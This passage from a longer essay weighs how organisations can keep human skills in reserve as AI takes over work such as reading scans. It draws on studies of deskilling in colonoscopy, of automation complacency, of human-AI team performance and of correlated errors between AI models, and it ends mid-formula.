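The US Navy abandoned one of its reserves and then partly restored it. Navigators had long used celestial navigation, finding their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. The Global Positioning System (GPS) was faster and accurate to within metres, while a good sextant reading might be off by a mile or two. According to *The Capital*, an Annapolis newspaper, the Navy ended its training in celestial navigation in 2006, resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011 and brought it back to the US Naval Academy in 2015. Instructors worried that GPS had no backup and that an enemy could attack it.

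The Navy gave future officers a few hours of lessons in navigating by the stars, enough to show them how the method works but hardly enough to make them good at it. It did not go back to using the method every day. Restoring even this much was easier because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, and international rules still required officers on merchant ships to learn it. A clinic that stopped reading scans without AI could recover the skill in the same way only if some other hospital still taught it.

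Interference with GPS has since become common near conflicts. Jammers overpower the satellites' weak signals, while spoofers send false ones that make a receiver show the wrong location. Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In June that year, the shipping analysis firm Windward found that interference affected around 970 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf.

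Most of those flights landed safely, mainly because they had other equipment. Airliners carry inertial systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements without an outside signal. Pilots can also use radio beacons or ask air traffic controllers for directions. When an airport lacks these alternatives, human skill may not be enough. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because the approach there depended on GPS, and resumed them once the airport had an approach that did not need it. The cancellations were inconvenient but endangered nobody.

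Near a coast, a ship's officers can check GPS against radar and compass bearings on landmarks if they suspect something is wrong. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, but a spoofed one may keep showing a plausible position. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and analysts blamed false GPS positions. The crew needed the habit of verifying the screen against the view outside, and a sextant would have been of little use.

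Sceptics can fairly conclude that the best backup for a machine is often a different kind of machine, but someone may still have to know how to use it. The FAA is keeping about 590 of America's roughly 900 radio beacons as a minimum network for GPS failures, and Casner's pilots had trouble navigating with this kind of beacon. Money spent on spare equipment may not provide a usable reserve if people lose the skill to operate it.

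### Why people make poor monitors

Bainbridge doubted that people watching a machine could stay alert while very little happened, and later experiments confirmed that reliable machines make this harder. This is a problem for what appears to be the cheapest way to keep a human reserve, which is to keep people at work watching the machine so that they see every case and can step in when something goes wrong.

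In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults. People caught about four-fifths of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability stayed constant. People who had only the engines to watch did well even with constant reliability. But employers usually install automation so that people can do other work, and in the experiment people with other work stopped checking a system that seemed dependable.

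People also defer to a machine when they do look. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experienced radiologists resisted better than beginners but still did much worse than usual. In another study, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

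People defer to human experts as well as to AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a study of chest X-rays in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. In another experiment, with 199 participants, screens that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. Participants liked these screens less than simpler ones, so an employer who chose software by asking staff which they preferred might well reject the safer design.

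### When people and AI decide together

If people often follow wrong advice and sometimes reject good advice, adding a person to a good AI system could lower its accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They compared human-AI teams with people working alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

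People and AI working together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one experiment in which AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Working with AI made people much more accurate, but anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI alone.

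When people were better than AI at the task, the two together outperformed either alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better, adding people lowered performance by about 0.54 standard deviations compared with AI alone. The losses came mainly in decisions, such as diagnosing an illness, while teams did better at creating things such as text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the meta-analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was going away.

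Later evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

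The figures are averages in standard deviations. By the 2026 estimate, the average result of people with AI would rank at about the 70th percentile of people working alone, but only at about the 36th percentile of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, so much of it probably tested models older than those now in use. If AI alone has since improved faster than people's ability to work with it, the gap in the second comparison may have widened.

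This is a serious objection to keeping a reserve by having a person approve every AI decision. The clinic would pay for the doctor's time, make more mistakes than the program alone and perhaps give the doctor little real practice. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, shows that a well-designed combination of doctors and AI can beat doctors working without AI. But MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists and AI together did better than AI would have alone.

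The objection is much weaker when applied to doctors who practise separately and take no part in the program's decisions. They cannot lower its accuracy while it works, and when it fails, the comparison with AI alone no longer matters because AI is not available. These experiments also measured immediate performance and did not test what people could still do alone a year later.

Giving people and AI separate tasks may be another way to avoid the loss. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. This finding was exploratory, and other features of those studies may explain it. But it suggests that a clinic could have its doctors read certain kinds of scan themselves, which would keep them in practice without having them second-guess the program. The doctors would need to be at least as good as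 the program at reading those scans, or patients would get less accurate results.

### Which skills to keep and how many people need them

A partial reserve should first cover the emergencies that people would have to handle if AI were unavailable. Routine scans can wait or be sent elsewhere, but some doctors need to be able to read the brain scans of suspected stroke patients unaided.

Casner's study of pilots suggests that the most obvious skill may not be the one that most needs practice. The pilots had kept their steering skills fairly well, but they needed more practice in keeping track of the situation and finding out what had gone wrong. An airline worried about manual flying might have them practise steering instead. Similarly, radiologists might need more practice in deciding which patients are in danger and recognising unfamiliar diseases than in measuring tumours.

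The number of people to keep in reserve depends on how much of the work is urgent, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose a clinic reads 300 scans a day with AI, of which 40 are urgent, and a doctor can read 20 a day unaided. The clinic needs two such doctors on duty when the AI fails, compared with 15 if it had to read every scan. It must keep more than two to cover nights, holidays and illness. An outage lasting weeks would require a larger reserve, because scans that could wait at first might become urgent.

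A single outstanding expert is a poor reserve. Liu and colleagues warn that a team can look well coordinated while sending every hard case to the same specialist, who may be asleep or already busy when the program fails. They recommend that more than one person be able to correct mistakes and that everyone know how to reach those people.

### How to practise and test readiness

Aviation rules set different limits for different flying skills. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can legally go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but after six months without practice they may no longer fly on instruments. A clinic could likewise test its doctors at intervals to learn when their results usually fall below an acceptable standard, and schedule practice before then. It couldn't simply copy the pilots' six-month limit, because skill at reading scans may fade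 at a different rate.

If AI helps doctors read scans better, as it seems to have done in MASAI, a hospital that switched it off one day a week so that doctors could practise would probably miss some cancers it could have found. The hospital can avoid much of this harm by having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's, or by having them practise on old scans with known outcomes. Both take time, but patients' scans are still read with AI.

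Old scans also make a good test, because managers can compare each doctor's answers with what the patient turned out to have. Liu and colleagues suggest that less experienced workers occasionally do tasks without AI, which can show whether it is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill. Airport security services test screeners on the job by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Screeners find out at once when they miss one, so the exercise also keeps them alert.

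A written examination or a familiar drill would not be enough. The Air France co-pilots had passed their required checks, and the BEA observed that crews usually knew which failure was coming in the simulator. A realistic drill would switch off the program without warning on a busy day, or make it give subtly wrong answers. Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing both outages and degraded output, and say that fallback procedures must work when time is short and the best person to help is busy. Such a drill could endanger patients, so a clinic would have to run it on copied cases or with a second team ready to step in.

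### Who pays for a shared reserve

A reserve that is worth its cost may still disappear if those who pay for it receive only part of the benefit. Suppose ten hospitals each spend £20,000 a year to keep one radiologist in practice and agree to help one another in an outage. Each radiologist reduces the group's expected losses by £50,000 a year, or £5,000 per hospital. A hospital that drops its radiologist gains £15,000 a year, because it saves £20,000 and loses only £5,000 in protection. But if all ten do the same, each ends up £30,000 a year worse off, because it loses £50,000 in protection.

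Good intentions may not be enough to keep such a group together. A hospital that trains young doctors to work unaided can lose them to a rival that spent nothing on training and so can offer higher pay. Skipping the training also saves money this year, while the outage it prepares for may be decades away.

One remedy is to require every hospital to help maintain the reserve, as aviation rules require every airline to train its pilots, so that none can undercut the others by not contributing. Alternatively, a health service could charge all hospitals a fee and pay a few of them to maintain the reserve. This would cost less than keeping a team in each hospital, but those few would need room for the extra patients and should not depend on the same AI system or data centre as the hospitals they back up.

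Either arrangement needs a way to check that the people it pays for can still do the work without AI. A hospital that only has to employ a certain number of radiologists can fill the posts with people who have not read a scan unaided for years. Payment would have to depend at least partly on unannounced tests, scheduled and marked by someone other than the hospital.

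## How well people perform when AI is taken away

Keeping part of a human reserve costs money, which a clinic wastes if its doctors would have kept their skills anyway. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* mentions a 2026 survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Measurements of AI's effect on skills are scarcer, and most come from doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and from students and programmers who are learning something new.

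To tell whether people have lost a skill since they started using AI, researchers need to know how they performed before they had it, or how similar people perform who never had it. Doing worse without AI than with it does not prove a loss of skill. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 28 of every 100 patients before her clinic buys an AI system, and in 34 of every 100 with it. If the system breaks down and she finds growths in 28 again, she has lost only the tool's help. If she finds them in only 22, she is doing worse than before the clinic bought the system.

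Even a fall to 22 could have two explanations. The doctor may have lost the skill, in which case she will do badly however hard she tries until she relearns it. Or she may have got into the habit of waiting for the system to point things out, and could recover within days once she starts searching for herself again. A lost skill is a far bigger problem for a clinic, although a patient on the first morning of an outage might fare equally badly either way.

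### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancers. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a growth.

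*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers looked back at the examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the system arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

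Before the system arrived, the doctors found a growth in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found a growth in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

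Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Their paper suggests that doctors who often have AI's help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. It cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while they used a similar system. Habit is a more plausible explanation than forgetting, since doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what a growth looks like.

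On the days with AI, the doctors found a growth in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3 per cent. AI therefore seems helpful compared with the days without it in the same months. But the doctors had done at least as well before they had AI, at 28.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, many other trials exaggerate its benefit, because they compare examinations with and without AI by the same doctors.

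But the figures would be the same if the later patients had fewer growths to find. Both rates would then be lower than before, and the rate with AI would still be higher than the rate without it by roughly the usual amount. An earlier trial of the same system found a relative gain of about 20 per cent, and in Poland the rate was about 13 per cent higher with AI than without it.

The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which allowed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for differences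 missing from the records.

In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, doubts that the adjustments were enough. She notes that the study does not make clear whether later patients were assigned to examinations without AI purely at random. The study also has no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, so it cannot show whether they had begun to hurry. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations. The two clinics with the best results at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this may be because unusually good results tend to be followed by more average ones.

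It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 6 per 100 examinations. They found six cancers before the system arrived and eight afterwards. There is no sign of a harmful change in these numbers, but they are too small to rule one out.

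### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, first without AI, then with it, then without it again after their clinics had taken it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study, but the Norwegian study used a different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

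| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, which is roughly what one would expect if AI had no lasting effect.

There are also reasons to be cautious about this result. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may have paid little attention to it. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors did ignore the AI, removing it would have had little effect on them. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their last set of examinations came on average about 17 months after their first, and improvement from ordinary practice over that time could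 have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the data for this group are consistent with anything between a fall to about 27 per cent and a rise to about 39 per cent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish results are a better guide to how doctors perform in a sudden outage, and the Norwegian results to how they perform some months after a supplier withdraws the product. A clinic would not have to retrain its doctors, but a short outage could end before they had recovered.

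A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because its doctors also went on using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations done with AI to the same number done without it in similar patients. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved, while the others showed no significant change.

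An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place in a single hospital and excluded beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, so the study cannot show whether they would have improved more without AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found in the same data that doctors had diagnosed invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. They suggest that the system may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the number of cancers was small. The tumours also averaged about two centimetres across, large enough for doctors to see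 without AI, so the team thinks a difference between the two groups of patients is a more likely explanation. The team also says that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have varied too much in length, patients and methods to support firm conclusions.

Colonoscopy studies that rely on detection rates count a tiny growth the same as one that is about to become cancer. A doctor's rate could therefore fall without much harm to her patients, or stay the same while she missed more of the dangerous growths.

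### How quickly habits change

Two experiments with fractions suggest that people can quickly get worse at working alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 Americans online and gave them 15 problems. One group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first twelve. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

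Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person who was bad at fractions could pass this test by asking the AI. The group with AI therefore probably kept more weak participants. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems first and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. How people had used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one:

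| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 77% | 7% |
| Had it and used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had it and used it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had it and reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

About three-fifths of those with the assistant used it mainly for answers. All four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to make an effort.

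The people who worked alone had just practised on increasingly hard problems and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Those who copied answers had missed this warm-up, but they had not lost the skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues also think that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they give up sooner when they have to work something out. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas a doctor operating on a patient would presumably try harder.

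The experiments still matter for interpreting the Polish study, because if performance without AI can drop before any skill has had time to fade, a drop after three months is not in itself evidence that a skill has faded. Researchers could test this by having the same doctors work without AI for several weeks, with no retraining, or by giving them a strong reason to concentrate. Either change should improve their results if the drop came from habit rather than lost skill.

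### People who learn with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who use AI while they are still learning. In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics in several sessions. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor based on the same model. Teachers had given this tutor hints and instructed it to withhold the answers.

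The ordinary chatbot raised the pupils' practice marks by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam taken without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

Cash and colleagues take this as evidence that harm depends on whether pupils can hand all of the practice over to the AI. Pupils with the tutor had to do some of the thinking themselves, and they learned, but no more than their classmates, even though the tutor had more than doubled their practice marks. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so neither their practice marks nor their own impressions would have warned a teacher. The experiment used an early model that often gave wrong answers and tested pupils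 soon after a few sessions, so it cannot show what several years of such practice would do.

In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a similar experiment with working programmers. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and had no obvious interest in a discouraging result. The 52 participants knew Python but not Trio, a library of code for programs that do several things at once. All of them had to complete a short task with Trio. They could look things up on the web, and half could also use an AI assistant.

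Afterwards everyone took a quiz on what they had learned. Scientific American reports that the group with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it 67 per cent. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers with AI had finished only slightly sooner, and that difference could be due to chance. Those who had asked the AI to explain things tended to score well, while those who had let it write the code scored worst.

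The experiment tested 52 people, a small sample, and quizzed them straight after a single task, so it shows only that people learned less in one sitting. It does suggest that never-skilling can also affect experienced programmers, because they become beginners again with every new tool, which happens often in a field that changes quickly. The weakness at finding errors matters most for verification, because a programmer who cannot find mistakes in code cannot check what an AI system writes.

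A study of trainee doctors in Kraków suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. Each had performed at least 500 examinations under supervision. The researchers then looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They were also better at finding sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall and are easy to miss.

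This difference is too large to be chance if one counts only the 6,000 patients. But there were only six doctors, and some people are better at finding growths. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent, so three good trainees in one group could produce the whole difference.

If the effect is real, it probably comes from the kind of help the AI gave. A trainee with a detection system still has to steer the camera, clean and inspect the bowel wall, and decide whether a marked spot is a growth. If he overlooks a growth, the mark immediately shows him what he missed. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts also taught the trainees to search more thoroughly. The doctors who had trained with AI took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, and the others took about eight, although the records lacked this figure for more than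 a third of examinations. A chatbot that writes out the solution to an equation leaves a pupil much less to do. The trainees' experience was closer to that of the Turkish pupils with the tutor, and the trainees also had a supervisor in the room.

### The accounting firm that withdrew its software

The experiments with AI cover minutes or months, but a human reserve could shrink over many years. The best evidence on that timescale is a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American.

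In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained how an accounting firm could lose so much skill without noticing. As the staff came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. These changes reinforced one another. An accountant who no longer follows a calculation will struggle to check it, and if she never tries, she won't notice that she can't. The software kept producing the accounts, so managers had little reason to step in, even though the staff were still responsible for work they no longer fully understood.

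These accountants no longer knew how to do the work, which is a greater loss than a lapsed habit of concentration. The difference between them and the doctors in Poland fits the idea that skills fade slowly. The doctors had used AI for a few months and still worked without it on some days, while the accountants had used their software continuously for more than ten years and had no regular practice without it.

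A case study of one firm cannot show how common such losses are. The researchers also had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived, so they had to reconstruct the decline from what people told them. Some accountants may have joined during the decade after the software arrived and never learned the tasks, in which case part of the loss would be never-skilling rather than deskilling.

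A firm can recover more easily if some of its employees once knew the task, because they can teach colleagues who never did. If its last experienced employee has retired, it has to start from manuals or hire from outside. This is less of a problem in accounting, where the rules are written down and a firm can usually take a few days over a difficult entry. Recovery is harder in radiology, because much of the skill is not in any manual and urgent cases cannot wait.

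### Bans and outages

Sudden interruptions of AI services let researchers test how people perform without AI on a scale they could not arrange themselves. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

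The first study by Kreitmeir and Raschky covered more than 8,000 users. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet restrictions also rose, so many Italians had probably regained access to ChatGPT. The recovery therefore may not show a quick return of unaided skill.

A repeat of the analysis with more than 36,000 users gave different results. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ChatGPT ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A sharp fall in everyone's output therefore does not seem to be a reliable finding. The beginners may have improved because they had been using ChatGPT badly, spending time on suggestions that did not work.

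Outages have had effects outside programming too. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares declined while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Investors had evidently begun using it to interpret announcements. Some may have been unable to interpret the news without it, but others may have preferred to wait an hour for it to return.

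None of these studies measures depletion directly. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy blocked it, too short a time for programmers to have lost much skill. The effects of the ban reflected the value of the tool and the disruption of losing it without notice. A similar ban today would affect people who have relied on AI for years and some who have never programmed without it. But it would also take away a far more capable tool, so even a much larger fall in output would not prove that people had become worse at programming. To show that, researchers would need to compare how well people work without AI with how well they worked before they had it, or with how well people of similar experience who chose not to use it work.

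### Whether unaided performance is the right measure

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still deny that they matter. They argue that if doctors will have AI in every examination from now on, we should judge them by how well they perform with it, just as we judge accountants by their work with a spreadsheet and not by their unaided arithmetic. In the sceptics' view, a test without AI measures how doctors perform in a situation that patients will rarely face.

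The averages support those who call the depletion harmless, as long as outages are rare and don't fall on unusually bad days. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. Suppose that doctors who get used to AI become six percentage points worse without it, as the Polish figures suggest, so that their unaided rate falls to 30.7 per cent. If the system is off on one day in a hundred, their average for the year is still about 44.6 per cent. It would have to be off on more than half of all days before patients as a group were worse off than without AI. A clinic can also postpone most colonoscopies until the system is working again.

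This reply depends most on the second of the four conditions for harmless depletion, that the substitute is available when people need it. The example assumes the figure of one day in a hundred, and the studies of doctors and students provide no evidence for it. The calculation also gives every day equal weight, but in an emergency department, where patients cannot come back next week, a few bad days could outweigh a small improvement on all the others.

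The reply also depends on the first condition, that AI improves people's performance while they have it. Its advantage in trials does not always appear in everyday practice. Zhou's own hospital tried a detection system for three months, found no significant difference in the detection rate and did not keep it. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from their system. For such doctors, no benefit would offset even a small loss of unaided skill.

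Doctors also need their own skill when the AI system is running but misses a growth, because they have to notice it without any sign that the system has failed. A test without AI measures this ability imperfectly, since people may search more carefully when they know the system is off than when they think it is helping them. A drill in which the system stays on but misses some growths would measure it better.

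## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

A clinic that doubts whether its doctors would notice a tumour the program missed could buy a second program to check the first. If the two programs made unrelated mistakes, the second would catch most of what the first overlooked. But if both learned from similar scans in similar ways, they may overlook the same tumours, and the second program would then add little protection. This can happen while both programs are running normally, so there would be no outage to alert the clinic.

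Most of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions and compare their mistakes one by one. This evidence may not apply exactly to programs that read scans.

### How to tell shared mistakes from ordinary agreement

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that are each 90 per cent accurate. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). High agreement alone therefore does not show that models think alike. Researchers have to compare the models' mistakes and count only the overlap beyond what chance would produce.

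Here are two possible results for a pair of programs that each read 90 scans in 100 correctly:

| Out of 100 scans | Unrelated mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs right | 81 | 85 |
| Only one right | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |

The second program corrects nine of the first one's ten errors when the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, but only five when they are related, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

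Error consistency expresses this as a single number. In the right-hand column, the programs are both right or both wrong on 90 scans, where chance would give 82. The excess is 8 out of a possible 18, or 0.44. A value of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means the programs fail on exactly the same scans. When two programs are equally accurate, as here, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their mistakes, usually written ρ (rho).

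Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for how confident each model was and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The second change matters for verification. If one program labels a tumour an infection and the other labels it a scar, the disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again, which she wouldn't have if both labelled it a scar.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

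Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
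| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

All pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5 per cent of those on Helm, agreed more often than random guessing would predict. In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted 30 vacancies. When their ratings differed from a human's, they tended to differ in the same direction.

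Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset where Kim and colleagues could check this. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

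The gap between 60 per cent and the 33 per cent expected from random guessing probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap. Test writers often include the result of a common slip among the wrong answers, so two students who had never met might both choose it. Aryo Gema and colleagues also estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the test used on Helm, contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Neither problem would explain why models from the same developer make more similar mistakes.

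### Forecasts by three companies' models

Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared three models on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. A model that gave a 70 per cent chance to something that did not happen had an error of +0.7. The models' errors had correlations of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

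The models answered after the events, so their training data might have included some of the outcomes. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three had been very confident and right, and the average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

These figures still overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. Two people who correctly say that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Elections and wars also depend partly on chance, which raises the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because that research did not test people on the same questions as the models.

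Spiro also tested whether people had begun to adopt the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the human forecasts had moved somewhat towards what the models would later predict. But they had also moved towards what actually happened, and once Spiro allowed for this, no clear influence of the models remained. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and because Metaculus users are unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models', so they had little reason to defer to AI.

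A further comparison suggested that the influence ran from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, people were too confident about the same kinds of question as the models, especially technology, and the models may have learned this from what people wrote. Spiro compared only five categories of question, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. If it is real, people are a less independent check on AI systems than the difference between brains and computers would suggest.

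### What ten opinions are worth

A standard formula converts correlation into the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

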